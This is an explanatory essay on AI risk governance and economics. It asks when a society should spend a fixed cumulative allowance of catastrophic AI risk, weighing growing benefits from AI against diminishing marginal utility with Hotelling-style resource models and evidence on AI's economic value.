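# Spending a fixed allowance of catastrophic AI risk: growing benefits against diminishing marginal utility

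## What does it mean to spend a fixed allowance of catastrophic AI risk?

A fixed allowance of catastrophic AI risk is a limit on the total probability of an AI catastrophe that a society will accept over a stated period. It resembles a carbon budget, which limits countries' total carbon dioxide emissions but not their emissions in any one year. Powerful AI systems could bring cheaper goods, new medicines and faster science, but they may also carry some chance of an irreversible catastrophe. If the limit is 1 percent, for example, any risk the society takes this year leaves less for later years, so somebody has to decide when to take it.

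Catastrophe here means an event from which humanity does not recover. *What is existential security*, a forum post on the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), lists three kinds: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent dystopia. A society spends part of its allowance when it permits something that could cause one, such as a training run whose result nobody can predict or the release of a model that might escape control. That part of the allowance is spent even if nothing goes wrong.

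Two measures of risk are easy to confuse. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the chance that it happens at any point in the whole period. A constant hazard rate *h* over *T* years gives a cumulative risk of 1 − e^(−*hT*), which is less than *hT* because the hazard at each moment applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year but gives a cumulative risk of about 11 percent.

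Now suppose the allowance is 1 percent over 20 years. A society could spend it in any of these ways, among many others:

| Schedule | Risk taken | Cumulative risk by year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | about 0.05% every year | 1% |
| All at once | 1% in year 1, then none | 1% |
| Late | none for 15 years, then about 0.2% a year | 1% |

Every schedule leaves a 99 percent chance of reaching year 21, but schedules differ in when people get the benefits of taking the risk. If the society takes the whole 1 percent in the first year (a front-loaded schedule), it has powerful AI for two decades. If it waits (a back-loaded schedule), it goes fifteen years without powerful AI but may then get a much better system for the same risk. A catastrophe in year 1 would also take away nineteen years of ordinary life that people would still have if the catastrophe came in year 20. Those years are a small part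 of the loss if the future would have lasted many centuries, but they matter more to anyone who cares mostly about people now alive.

A society can wait only if it can stop taking risk. Gan separates the hazard of building a stronger model, which a pause removes, from the hazard of operating existing models, which continues through the pause. The table's fifteen years at zero risk are therefore an idealisation.

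A 1 percent allowance is large. US policymakers value a life at around 10 million dollars. At that value, as the economist Charles Jones points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, more than a year's US GDP per head. How large the allowance should be is a separate question from when to spend it.

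### Stock limits and flow limits

An allowance limits the total risk ever taken (a stock), while most safety rules limit the risk per year, month or hour of operation (a flow) and start counting afresh each period. A flow limit that matched the even schedule would hold the hazard to 0.05 percent a year. Over 20 years it would permit the same total risk as the allowance, but it would keep permitting risk after that, up to a total of 4.9 percent over a century and nearly 40 percent over a thousand years.

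Under a flow limit, unused risk also doesn't carry over. A society that takes no risk one year may not take double the next, so it has no reason to save risk for later. The question of when to take the risk arises only when the limit is on the total.

Ord's book has two examples that show how much a flow limit and a stock limit can differ. If humanity got existential risk down to 1 percent per century and kept it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, about a twentieth of the time it has already survived. If it instead cut the risk by a tenth every century, starting from 1 percent, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would stay above 90 percent, however many centuries passed. The shrinking risks add up to a finite sum, so a flow limit that falls fast enough also acts as a stock limit, in this case one of just under 10 percent. Ord concludes, in a line quoted by *What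 is existential security*, that humanity needs "a strict risk budget over our entire future". His budget covers every source of existential risk and has no end date, while an AI allowance covers one source over a few decades.

### A cap of 1 percent a month

The closest real proposal is in *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The post listed four ways the US government could slow the most advanced AI development. The group preferred a cap on risk, if officials had time to prepare and could execute it well. Third-party assessors with employee-level access would estimate how much existential risk a company was going to create over a specific future period. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and hold the company to a rule such as "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month".

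The group offered the number only for the sake of example, and its derivation is worth following. Suppose that at full speed it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that this sprint carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Suppose too that a good regime could cut the chance to about 40 percent without letting China overtake the United States. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Spread that over three companies and 18 months and each company gets a little under 1 percent a month. (If the regime stretched the 18 months to 30, the same total would leave only about 0.6 percent.)

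The monthly figure is therefore based on a total, but that total is a forecast of what the regime could achieve, and the cap does not enforce it. Three companies that each ran at the full 1 percent a month would create a 30 percent chance of catastrophe in a year and a 66 percent chance in three years without breaking the rule. The group also expects risk to be lower early in the period than late, so it would set the monthly maximum above the average, which would loosen the limit on total risk further. With a maximum of 2 percent, three companies that used all of it for 18 months would reach 66 percent, not far below the full-speed figure. A limit on the sum would let companies take more risk in some months than in others and still hold the total at 40 percent.

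The AI Futures Project calls its own threshold "enormously high". By comparison, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft, allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. The project defends its threshold by arguing that even 1 percent may be very hard to reach while AI capabilities change so quickly.

Any limit of this kind, monthly or total, requires someone to measure the risk being taken, and there is barely any way to do that. The group notes that a published risk report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains no numerical estimates of risk. It is also not obvious when the event has occurred. A test such as "more than a billion people are dead" is clear, but governments may have lost the power to intervene long before it is met. "The CEO can no longer turn off their own datacenter" would be met early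 enough to be useful, but it is much vaguer.

No regulator or AI company appears to have adopted a cumulative allowance by late 2026. The Centre for Future Generations found that government agencies commonly set acceptable levels of risk for nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals. For AI, the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which polled 166 experts, started from the premise that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

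Newer proposals mostly limit quantities other than risk, such as computing power. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes tradable permits for the computing power used in high-stakes training runs, with a cap for each period and a heavier charge for developers with weak safeguards. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour better. He would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not specify an initial level. A company could comply with either scheme without anyone adding up the total risk. The total matters because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative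 (2025) observed, society accepts the risk of all companies together, while discussions of risk management often focus on one company at a time.

### Does the budget refill when nothing goes wrong?

A much odder proposal included a stock of risk from the start. On 30 September 2016, SquirrelInHell, a user of the forum LessWrong, posted *Risk Contracts*, a self-described crackpot idea that took about 35 minutes to write, by the author's own log. It would make the right to risk destroying the world a tradable permit, like a permit to emit carbon dioxide, and anyone could run a dangerous experiment after buying enough risk budget to cover it. In the sample rules, the holder starts with a 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of destroying the world, deducts the estimated probability of disaster for each action, and never lets the balance fall below zero. Transferring budget brings a further deduction for the chance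 that the recipient will break the contract. Anyone who creates a new intelligent agent must give it a share of the budget on the same terms. In the comments, the author suggested an initial 10⁻¹⁵ for every human then alive, or roughly 7 in a million for humanity.

Much of the discussion was about measurement, where the critics had the stronger argument. Carbon dioxide emissions are easy to measure, but nobody can measure the probability of the world ending to twelve decimal places. The author answered that upper bounds would be enough, as they are for components in rocket design. A critic replied by citing Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed although its models showed little risk.

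Another commenter objected that the budget "replenishes". Someone deciding on Thursday whether to drive to the cinema on Friday should count the one-in-ten-million risk of death against the trip. By Saturday, if they are safely home, they have lost nothing and have a whole future to risk again. The commenter also gave the example of Russian roulette with a fresh spin before each pull. A player who starts with a budget of 1 and deducts a sixth for each pull must stop after six pulls, yet would have a 28 percent chance of surviving seven. Seven pulls use 117 percent of the budget if they are deducted separately, but 72 percent if they are treated as a single event.

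The roulette puzzle arises from adding probabilities. If the player adds hazards instead, each pull contributes 0.18 and seven contribute 1.28, which converts to a probability of 72 percent however the pulls are grouped. The author replied that the correction hardly matters at small probabilities. For example, twenty yearly risks of 0.05 percent add up to 1 percent, while the exact total is 0.995 percent.

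The cinema point is harder to dismiss. A society that has used up its 1 percent allowance and survived still has its whole future ahead of it. If twenty years of AI progress were worth a 1 percent risk, and another twenty years would bring the same progress for the same risk, the survivors have no obvious reason to refuse. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would assess each new risk without counting the risks already taken. A fixed allowance therefore needs a further justification, as well as some means of enforcement.

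A fixed allowance can still be a coherent limit. It caps the probability of catastrophe as judged on the first day, and survivors break that cap if they grant themselves another 1 percent every twenty years. Judged from the first day, five rounds come to 4.9 percent, and with enough rounds the total approaches certainty. The people who vote on a renewal in year 21 will have survived whether the original risk was 1 percent or 30 percent. Their survival is weak evidence that the risk was low, and the commenter was right that a sensible rule should use it. Assessors can do so without increasing the allowance, by lowering their estimate of the risk from a given model so that it uses up less.

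SquirrelInHell's reason for fixing the total was that many people act separately, and each might find a one-in-a-thousand risk of destroying the world reasonable for a huge personal gain. A shared total keeps those individual risks from adding up. Whatever the motive for the limit, the problem of timing depends on the commitment holding, because people who expect a refill whenever the allowance runs out have no reason to save it.

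### What an extra 100 dollars is worth

To choose between spending risk now and spending it later, a society has to compare benefits to people in different circumstances. Economists start from consumption, the goods and services a person uses in a year, and ask how much wellbeing it produces. The wellbeing added by one more unit of consumption is its marginal utility. Most people accept that marginal utility falls as consumption rises, since a poor household spends an extra 100 dollars on food or heating, while a rich one may not notice the money.

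The usual way to make this precise is the constant-elasticity utility function, in which a person who consumes *c* has wellbeing

$$u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

or the natural logarithm of *c* in the special case where γ equals 1. Marginal utility is then c^(−γ). The number γ is the elasticity of marginal utility: when consumption rises by 1 percent, marginal utility falls by about γ percent.

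Suppose one person consumes 40,000 dollars a year, another consumes 80,000, and each receives an extra 100 dollars. When γ is 1, doubling consumption halves marginal utility, so the richer person gains as much wellbeing as the poorer one would from 50 dollars. When γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts marginal utility to a quarter, so the richer person gains as much as the poorer one would from 25 dollars. When γ is 0, both gain the same amount.

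The two people can also be the same person at different dates, which is how γ enters the problem of the allowance. "Constant elasticity" means that each doubling of consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar by the same proportion, whether it takes someone from 40,000 dollars to 80,000 or from 4 million to 8 million. That is a strong assumption for a world that AI might make very rich. Wellbeing also has a ceiling in this formula whenever γ is above 1. With γ at 2, for example, wellbeing equals −1/*c*, which rises towards zero as consumption grows but never reaches it.

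One reason to save the allowance is that the same amount of risk may bring larger benefits later, because later systems can do more or because safety research has made equally powerful systems less dangerous. For example, a tenth of a percentage point of risk that brings each person 100 dollars of extra consumption this year might bring several hundred in fifteen years.

Falling marginal utility, by contrast, favours spending the allowance early. If the economy grows in the meantime, the people who receive the several hundred dollars will be richer than people are today, and each dollar will add less to their lives. This effect is stronger the higher γ is and the faster consumption grows. AI progress may well drive both the growth in benefits and the fall in marginal utility, since the improvements that increase the benefit from a unit of risk would also tend to make everyone richer before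 the society spends it.

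## When does saving the allowance pay, and when does spending it early?

A short formula combines the growth in benefits with the fall in marginal utility to give the rate at which a unit of risk gains or loses value while a society waits to spend it.

The formula simplifies by assuming that risk within the 1 percent limit has only one downside, which is that the society can't take the same risk at another time. A tenth of a percentage point therefore uses up a tenth of the allowance whether the society spends it in year 1 or in year 20. Gan also reports the chance of catastrophe and the services that customers lose without converting one into the other. A society might also care that a catastrophe would destroy more at one date than at another, but a cap on probability doesn't account for that.

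### One unit of risk, now or in fifteen years

Let a unit be a tenth of a percentage point of risk, and let *b*(*t*) be the extra consumption, in dollars per person, that it buys at date *t*. Multiplying by marginal utility at that date, *c*(*t*)^(−γ), turns the dollars into wellbeing. Multiplying again by e^(−ρ*t*) applies pure time preference. Take ρ to be 1 percent a year, so that wellbeing fifteen years from now counts for 14 percent less than wellbeing today. Judged from today, a unit spent at date *t* is then worth

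$$e^{-\rho t}\; b(t)\; c(t)^{-\gamma}$$

Suppose the benefit per unit of risk grows at a steady rate g_b and consumption per person at a steady rate g_c. Marginal utility then falls at γg_c a year. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so the value of a unit changes each year at the rate

$$g_b - \gamma g_c - \rho$$

If this is positive, a unit of the allowance is worth more next year than this year, so the society should save it, and if this is negative, the society should spend the unit now.

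For example, suppose that spending a unit of the allowance today gives each person 100 dollars, the benefit grows 10 percent a year and γ is 1.5. In fifteen years the same unit gives each person 448 dollars. If consumption grows 2 percent a year over that time, from 40,000 dollars to 54,000, each dollar then adds 64 percent as much wellbeing as it does now. Time preference takes off another 14 percent, so the 448 dollars are worth as much as 246 dollars today, and waiting has more than doubled the value of the unit. If consumption grows 8 percent a year, to 133,000 dollars, each dollar adds only 17 percent as much wellbeing. After the same reduction for time preference, the 448 dollars are worth 64 dollars today, and the society would have done better to spend the unit at the start.

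Setting the growth rate of the value to zero gives the break-even elasticity:

$$\gamma^{*} = \frac{g_b - \rho}{g_c}$$

A society should save its allowance if its γ is below the break-even elasticity and spend it early if its γ is above. For three combinations of growth rates, the table gives the break-even elasticity and the value, in today's dollars, of a unit that would buy 100 dollars today but is held for fifteen years.

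| Benefit per unit of risk grows | Consumption grows | Break-even γ | Worth after 15 years, γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 2% a year | 4.5 | $286 | $246 | $212 |
| 10% a year | 8% a year | 1.125 | $116 | $64 | $35 |
| 2% a year | 2% a year | 0.5 | $86 | $74 | $64 |

In the top row, AI gets better or safer quickly while the economy grows at about its usual rate. Saving is better there unless γ is very high, because 2 percent growth makes people only a third richer in fifteen years. In the middle row, AI improves just as fast but the gains spread through the whole economy, and the break-even γ drops from 4.5 to 1.125. People who disagree about whether to wait may therefore agree about how fast AI will improve but disagree about how much that will raise everyone's consumption.

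Pure time preference matters less in the middle row, where consumption grows quickly, than in the other two, where it grows slowly. Setting ρ to zero shifts the middle break-even value by an eighth of a point, to 1.25, and the others by half a point, to 5 in the first row and 1 in the last.

The growth rates need not stay the same for ever. Suppose safety research makes each unit of risk buy 10 percent more every year for a decade, after which the easy improvements run out and the figure drops to 2 percent. With consumption growing at 2 percent and γ at 1.5, the value of a unit rises 6 percent a year for ten years and then falls 2 percent a year. The best date to spend is year 10. In general the society should wait for as long as g_b exceeds γg_c + ρ and spend when it no longer does, as long as it doesn't expect g_b to pull ahead again later. (A society that doesn't know its growth rates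 in advance has a harder problem.)

### Benefits that only keep pace with the economy

In the bottom row, the benefit per unit of risk grows exactly as fast as consumption, so a unit always adds the same percentage to consumption. It might add 100 dollars when consumption is 40,000 dollars, or 200 dollars when consumption is 80,000. Saving the unit is usually a mistake, even though it brings more dollars.

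If benefits and incomes both grow at rate *g*, the value of a unit of the allowance changes at (1 − γ)*g* − ρ a year. When γ is 1, the same percentage gain adds the same wellbeing at any income, so growth cancels out and only time preference, ρ, remains, which favours spending now. When γ is above 1, richer people get less wellbeing from the same percentage gain, so the case for spending early is stronger, and faster growth strengthens it further. With γ at 2 and ρ at 1 percent, a unit loses 3 percent of its value each year at 2 percent growth and 9 percent at 8 percent growth.

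So if γ is 1 or more, an advocate of waiting has to show that AI's benefits will grow faster than the economy by at least (γ − 1)g_c + ρ, not just that they will grow. At γ = 1.5, this margin is 2 percentage points a year if the economy grows 2 percent a year, and 5 points if it grows 8 percent.

When γ is below 1, a richer person gets more wellbeing from the same percentage gain in consumption, so saving the allowance can be better than spending it early even though the benefit grows only as fast as consumption. Saving is better if (1 − γ)*g* is larger than ρ. With 2 percent growth and ρ at 1 percent, saving is better only if γ is below 0.5.

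### Gains that last

The analysis so far assumes that a unit of risk raises consumption for a single year, as when a risky model does useful work for a year and then becomes obsolete. But a medicine or new material discovered with the help of a risky model could raise consumption permanently. The condition for spending early is the same in this case, even though a society that waits fifteen years loses fifteen years of the benefit.

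Suppose a unit spent at date *t* raises consumption at every later date by a fraction β(*t*), so that the gain in its first year is *b*(*t*) = β(*t*)*c*(*t*). The gain at a later date *s* is β(*t*)*c*(*s*), and adding up its discounted wellbeing from *t* onwards gives

$$\int_t^\infty e^{-\rho s}\,\beta(t)\,c(s)^{1-\gamma}\,ds \;=\; \frac{e^{-\rho t}\, b(t)\, c(t)^{-\gamma}}{\rho + (\gamma-1)g_c}$$

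A permanent gain is worth the value of a one-off gain divided by a term that doesn't depend on the date, so it is worth a fixed multiple of its first year. With γ at 1.5 and ρ at 1 percent, the multiple is 50 when consumption grows 2 percent a year and 20 when it grows 8 percent. The multiple is the same for a unit spent today and a unit spent in year 15, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. The calculation already includes the years lost by waiting, because a society that delays a year gives up the first year's gain, and g_b has to be high enough to make up for it.

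Suppose the percentage gain from spending a unit of the allowance never changes, so that β is constant. Because the multiple is fixed, the value of a unit then falls at ρ + (γ − 1)g_c a year. This rate is also the denominator, which must be positive for the total to be finite. So whenever the total is finite, the society should take a permanent percentage gain of constant size immediately, even if γ is below 1.

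Saving has a smaller advantage when the gains stop at a fixed calendar date. For example, the risky model might discover a medicine that researchers would find anyway by year 40. A unit of the allowance spent now would then provide the medicine for 40 years, compared with 25 years for a unit spent in year 15. In the example with 2 percent consumption growth and γ at 1.5, this reduces the value of the saved unit from 246 dollars to 176, which is still more than the value of spending it now.

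### An asset that earns no interest

Harold Hotelling, an American economist, worked out the original form of this condition for mines and oil wells in *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (1931). According to *Hotelling's Theorem*, a short explanation of the paper, his insight was that a deposit in the ground is an asset, like money in the bank. The owner of an oil well gains from leaving the oil underground if its price is rising faster than the interest rate. If the price is rising more slowly, the owner does better to pump and sell the oil now and bank the money.

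For a risk allowance, *b* takes the place of the oil price. The condition for saving can be rearranged as g_b > ρ + γg_c, where the right-hand side takes the place of the interest rate. It is the return a person whose consumption grows at g_c would need to save a dollar instead of spending it today. At γ equal to 1.5, that return is 4 percent a year if consumption grows 2 percent, and 13 percent if consumption grows 8 percent. If *b* grows 10 percent a year, it is better to save the allowance in the first case and spend it early in the second.

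Hotelling's oil owners don't all sell at once or all wait, because their choices change the price. If many of them hold back, oil becomes scarce and today's price goes up, which tempts some of them to sell. The price settles on a path that rises at the rate of interest, so an owner does equally well by selling this year or next. Sriket and Suen (2021), in *Sources of Economic Growth in Models with Non-Renewable Resources*, describe this as a no-arbitrage condition, because people will hold both the resource and machinery only if the resource gains value as fast as the machinery earns a return.

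In the table, by contrast, the benefit and the consumption at each date stay the same however much risk the society spends then, so if waiting is right for the first tenth of a percentage point, it is right for the last. The society should spend all ten units at the single best date. With constant growth rates, that date is either the first or the last day of the period. In the middle row, the break-even γ lies between 1.12 and 1.13, so moving from one to the other would shift the whole allowance by twenty years.

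Part of this result comes from assuming that the tenth unit of risk brings as much benefit as the first. A sensible society would spend its first units each year on the most useful experiments and releases, and later units on less useful ones. Suppose doubling the risk in a year brings only 41 percent more benefit (the benefit rises with the square root of the risk). Under the best schedule, yearly risk then changes at a rate of 2(g_b − γg_c − ρ) a year. The same condition decides whether risk rises or falls over time, but the change is gradual. With γ at 1.5, ρ at 1 percent and benefits improving at 10 percent a year, yearly risk would rise 12 percent a year if consumption grows at 2 percent, and fall 6 percent a year if consumption grows at 8 percent.

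### When AI supplies everything people consume

The other reason for a gradual schedule is that the benefits of AI might be large enough to make people richer by themselves. In the extreme case they are all of consumption. If the society spends the allowance at a rate *x*(*t*), each person consumes

$$c(t) = b(t)\,x(t)$$

This is a limiting case. No economy today fits it, but one might come close if AI systems ended up doing nearly all the work and taking more risk meant running more capable systems.

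The method is Hotelling's. On the best schedule a unit of risk must be worth the same at every date, because otherwise the society could raise total wellbeing by moving a little risk from a date where a unit is worth less to a date where it is worth more. The growth rate of the value must therefore be zero: g_b − γg_c − ρ = 0. Consumption now grows at g_b + g_x, where g_x is the rate at which yearly risk-taking changes. Substituting and solving for g_x gives

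$$g_x = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g_b - \rho}{\gamma}$$

The table shows the results for benefits that improve 10 percent a year and a ρ of 1 percent. The last column adds a requirement that the society use the whole allowance within twenty years.

| γ | Yearly change in risk-taking | Consumption growth | Half the allowance gone, no end date | Share used in the first 10 years of a 20-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
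| 0.5 | +8% | 18% | no solution | 31% |
| 1 | −1% | 9% | 69 years | 52% |
| 1.5 | −4% | 6% | 17 years | 60% |
| 2 | −5.5% | 4.5% | 13 years | 63% |

Consumption grows at (g_b − ρ)/γ a year on each of these schedules, and substituting that rate into the formula for the break-even elasticity gives γ itself. The earlier calculation took consumption growth as given, so the society compared its γ with the break-even value and went to one extreme. Here the society shifts its spending of risk earlier or later until consumption growth makes the two equal. Spending everything on the first day would be terrible, since people would have nothing to live on afterwards.

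Faster improvement in AI strengthens both the case for waiting and the case for spending early. When γ is 1, the two effects cancel, and risk-taking falls at 1 percent a year whether benefits improve by 5 percent annually or by 50. When γ is above 1, the case for spending early gains more, so faster improvement leads to earlier spending. With γ at 2, raising g_b from 10 percent to 20 percent cuts the time to spend half the allowance from 13 years to under 7. This result depends entirely on the later benefits going to people whom AI has already made rich.

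When γ is 0.5, risk-taking should rise 8 percent a year, and without an end date there is no best schedule. Risk that rises forever adds up to an infinite total, which no finite allowance can cover. Whatever schedule the society picks, it could do better by shifting risk further into the future. The same is true whenever γ is at or below 1 − ρ/g_b, which is 0.9 with these numbers. With an end date there is a best schedule, but it depends on the date. When γ is 0.5, the society uses half its allowance in the last six and a half years of a twenty-year window, and in the last nine years of a hundred-year window.

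The results in the last column of the table are less extreme than those in the others. Across a fourfold range of γ, a society with twenty years to spend its allowance would use between about a third and two thirds of it in the first ten. Over so short a period, people's need for something to live on every year keeps the schedule fairly close to even.

### When AI supplies part of it

Actual consumption would come partly from AI and partly from everything else. If *y* is the consumption people would have with no AI risk, then total consumption is *c* = *y* + *bx*. The society spends risk only in the years when a unit of it is worth most, and in those years total consumption grows at (g_b − ρ)/γ, as before.

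If γ is 2, benefits improve 10 percent a year, and spending the whole allowance today would provide one year's consumption, then total consumption should grow 4.5 percent a year during the spending period. If other consumption grows 2 percent a year, the society takes no risk for the first 22 years, then starts slowly, takes the most risk 15 years after starting, and tapers off. If other consumption grows 8 percent a year, the society starts at once and uses the whole allowance in a little over seven years, by which time people are rich enough without it.

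In both cases the direction agrees with the break-even elasticity in the first table (4.5 is above 2, and 1.125 is below it), but the spending is spread out. The size of the allowance now matters too. If spending it all today would be worth about six years' consumption or more, the society with 2 percent growth should start spending immediately. An allowance that large would make people so much richer, whenever they spent it, that some of the benefit is worth having now.

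### The oil models of 1974

In 1974 Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal in one paper, and Joseph Stiglitz in another, extended Hotelling's model of a mine to a growing economy. Stiglitz (1974), in *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, listed three forces that could offset a fixed supply of oil or minerals: technical change, the replacement of resources by capital such as machinery, and returns to scale. He looked for the best rates of extraction and saving together. Groth and Schou (2002), in *Can non-renewable resources alleviate the knife-edge character of endogenous growth?*, describe his model as one in which people make output from capital, labour and the resource, and steady technical progress comes from outside the model. He left out extraction costs and all uncertainty. Dasgupta and Heal's model was similar but ignored labour and population growth.

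Total extraction over all future time cannot exceed the stock in the ground, just as total risk cannot exceed the allowance. Technical progress corresponds to g_b, since it lets a barrel produce more each year. Groth and Schou also prove that, on steady growth paths in their version of the model, resource use falls at a constant rate equal to the share of the remaining stock used each year. The same property holds for the allowance, so with γ at 2, risk is spent at a yearly rate of 5.5 percent of what is left.

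Groth and Schou suggest interpreting the stock as environmental quality, which pollution reduces until it reaches a threshold that triggers an ecological catastrophe. This is closer to a risk allowance than oil is, but crossing the threshold causes a catastrophe, while exceeding a risk allowance only makes one more likely than society intended.

The oil models differ from the all-AI economy in how much the resource contributes to output. Economists usually put the output elasticity of fuels and minerals below 0.05, meaning that 1 percent less of them cuts output by less than 0.05 percent. If accepted risk had a similar elasticity and technical progress raised output 2 percent a year, the best schedule with γ at 2 would cut risk-taking by 2.9 percent a year and use half the allowance in 24 years. This calculation leaves out capital to simplify the algebra. With γ at 0.5, risk-taking would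 stay level. The bottom row of the first table has the same break-even value because in both cases, if risk is held constant, output and the benefit of an extra unit of risk both grow at 2 percent a year.

These models assume that nothing can be produced without the resource, and that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is exactly one. Stiglitz concluded that policy and preferences can change the long-run growth rate, but Sriket and Suen show that this fails unless the elasticity between labour and the resource is one, and most estimates for energy are lower. For accepted AI risk, the elasticity seems likely to be high. People produced plenty before anyone took any AI risk, so the version in which AI's benefits are added to other consumption is probably nearer the truth than either oil model.

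*Resource Management in a Trading Economy* (1978), which Dasgupta and Heal later wrote with a co-author, considers a country that can invest abroad at a rate of return it doesn't influence. Its best rate of depletion depends on neither ρ nor γ, because it can extract whenever that brings in the most money at the going interest rate, and lend or borrow to get the consumption path it wants. Without trade, both ρ and γ matter a great deal. In the all-AI economy with γ at 1, for instance, raising ρ from 1 percent to 3 percent shortens the time to spend half the allowance from 69 years to 23.

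A single country with its own risk allowance might be able to borrow against later benefits. If it could borrow at 5 percent while the benefit per unit of risk grew at 10 percent, it should save the allowance and borrow in the meantime, whatever its γ. The world as a whole has nobody to borrow from, so whether to save an allowance that covers everyone still depends on γ.

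## Does a unit of risk buy more benefit as time passes?

The examples so far assume that the benefit per unit of risk, *b*, grows at 10 percent or 2 percent a year. Neither figure came from data. Nobody has measured the benefit per unit of catastrophic risk in any year, so nobody knows how fast it grows. Economists have measured part of what people and firms gain from AI, but there are only guesses about the risk taken to obtain those gains.

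To keep the halves apart, suppose that a given step in AI development, such as releasing a somewhat better model, always carries the same risk. Then *b* grows only if the step is worth more at a later date. (If safety research makes the step less dangerous, that is a separate reason to wait.)

### Why a step could be worth more later

Economic growth is one reason a unit of risk can bring more benefit later. Everyone can use the same medicine or program at once, so a discovery that cuts costs by 1 percent saves more dollars in a richer economy. This only makes *b* grow as fast as consumption, which usually isn't enough to justify waiting. A larger population increases the total gain but not the gain per person. If the population grows 1 percent a year, a society should add a percentage point to g_b only if it values the total wellbeing of everyone alive rather than the average.

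More capable models could also raise *b*, because a later model may finish work that today's models cannot do at all. But building that model carries risk too, so better models raise *b* only if their benefits grow faster than their dangers.

Cheaper computing power has no such complication. Once a developer has trained a model, more chips let more people use it, or let each person use it for harder problems. Gan cites an estimate that the computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. But part of that growth came from companies spending more on chips, and spending can't keep doubling for twenty years.

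The last reason is that firms need time to reorganise. Electric motors and computers both took years to show up in productivity statistics, because firms first had to redesign their work and train people. If firms are reorganising around today's AI, they may get more out of the next model later than they would now. But some learning requires using the next model itself. Delaying a release by ten years delays that learning too, and in that case waiting adds nothing to *b*.

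### What users have gained so far

The best direct evidence on benefits comes from estimates of consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They surveyed 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. From the share who said yes at each price, they estimated that the average user would want $98 to give up the tools for a month in 2025 and $124.50 in 2026. Over twelve months and all users, that comes to $116 billion a year in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026.

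The offers were hypothetical, and a few people account for much of the total. Half of users would have given up the tools for about 11 dollars, while 12 percent would have refused even 500. The team counted nothing above 500 dollars, so the total may be too low.

Most of the growth up to March 2026 came from users valuing the tools more, but since then it has come from new users. *What is generative AI worth?*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab web page that tracks the same measure, gives 183 billion dollars for July 2026, 58 percent more than a year earlier. The average value per user fell slightly between March and July, though one small fall in a survey is weak evidence of a plateau. Still, 56 percent of American adults already used generative AI in late 2025, so the number of users cannot double again.

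The 183 billion dollars is also the value of everything released to date, while *b* is the value the next step would add. If society stopped releasing new models tomorrow, it would keep most of the 183 billion, and that value might grow as more people adopted the existing tools.

### From lines of code to software that people use

AI has gone furthest in the software industry, where the gains shrink at each stage of production. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same calendar week a year earlier, so that the comparison group would include few people already using AI privately. The table shows each measure of output after a developer has adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete,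 agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone), as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Requests to merge changes into a project | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

People still have to review the code and decide what to ship, and they have not become seventeen times faster at it. The gains shrink further when the software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues also tracked four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. They can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet. Their data also leave out the software that companies write for themselves, which may provide much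 of the benefit.

The same study has some evidence that later tools do more. Autocomplete, which GitHub launched in 2022, raised releases by about 10 percent, and all three generations together raised them by 30 percent. A gain that triples in three or four years is growing by 30 to 45 percent a year, even after the bottlenecks. But an agent that works unsupervised is probably also more dangerous than autocomplete, and the study does not cover that risk.

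Other estimates vary a lot. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to spot AI-written Python in the work of 160,000 developers and estimated that AI had raised output by only 3.6 percent. According to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, that figure is for the end of 2024, before most developers had agents, and experienced programmers got nearly all of the gain.

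### How far firms have got

Outside software, many firms have yet to start using AI. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys businesses about their AI use every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, where the consultancy Kent Applied republishes the results, shows the share of firms using AI rising from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent around the start of October 2026. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the October share was 40.7 percent, according to Willison's (2026) plot of the data in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, gives 18 percent of firms for the winter of 2025–26, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

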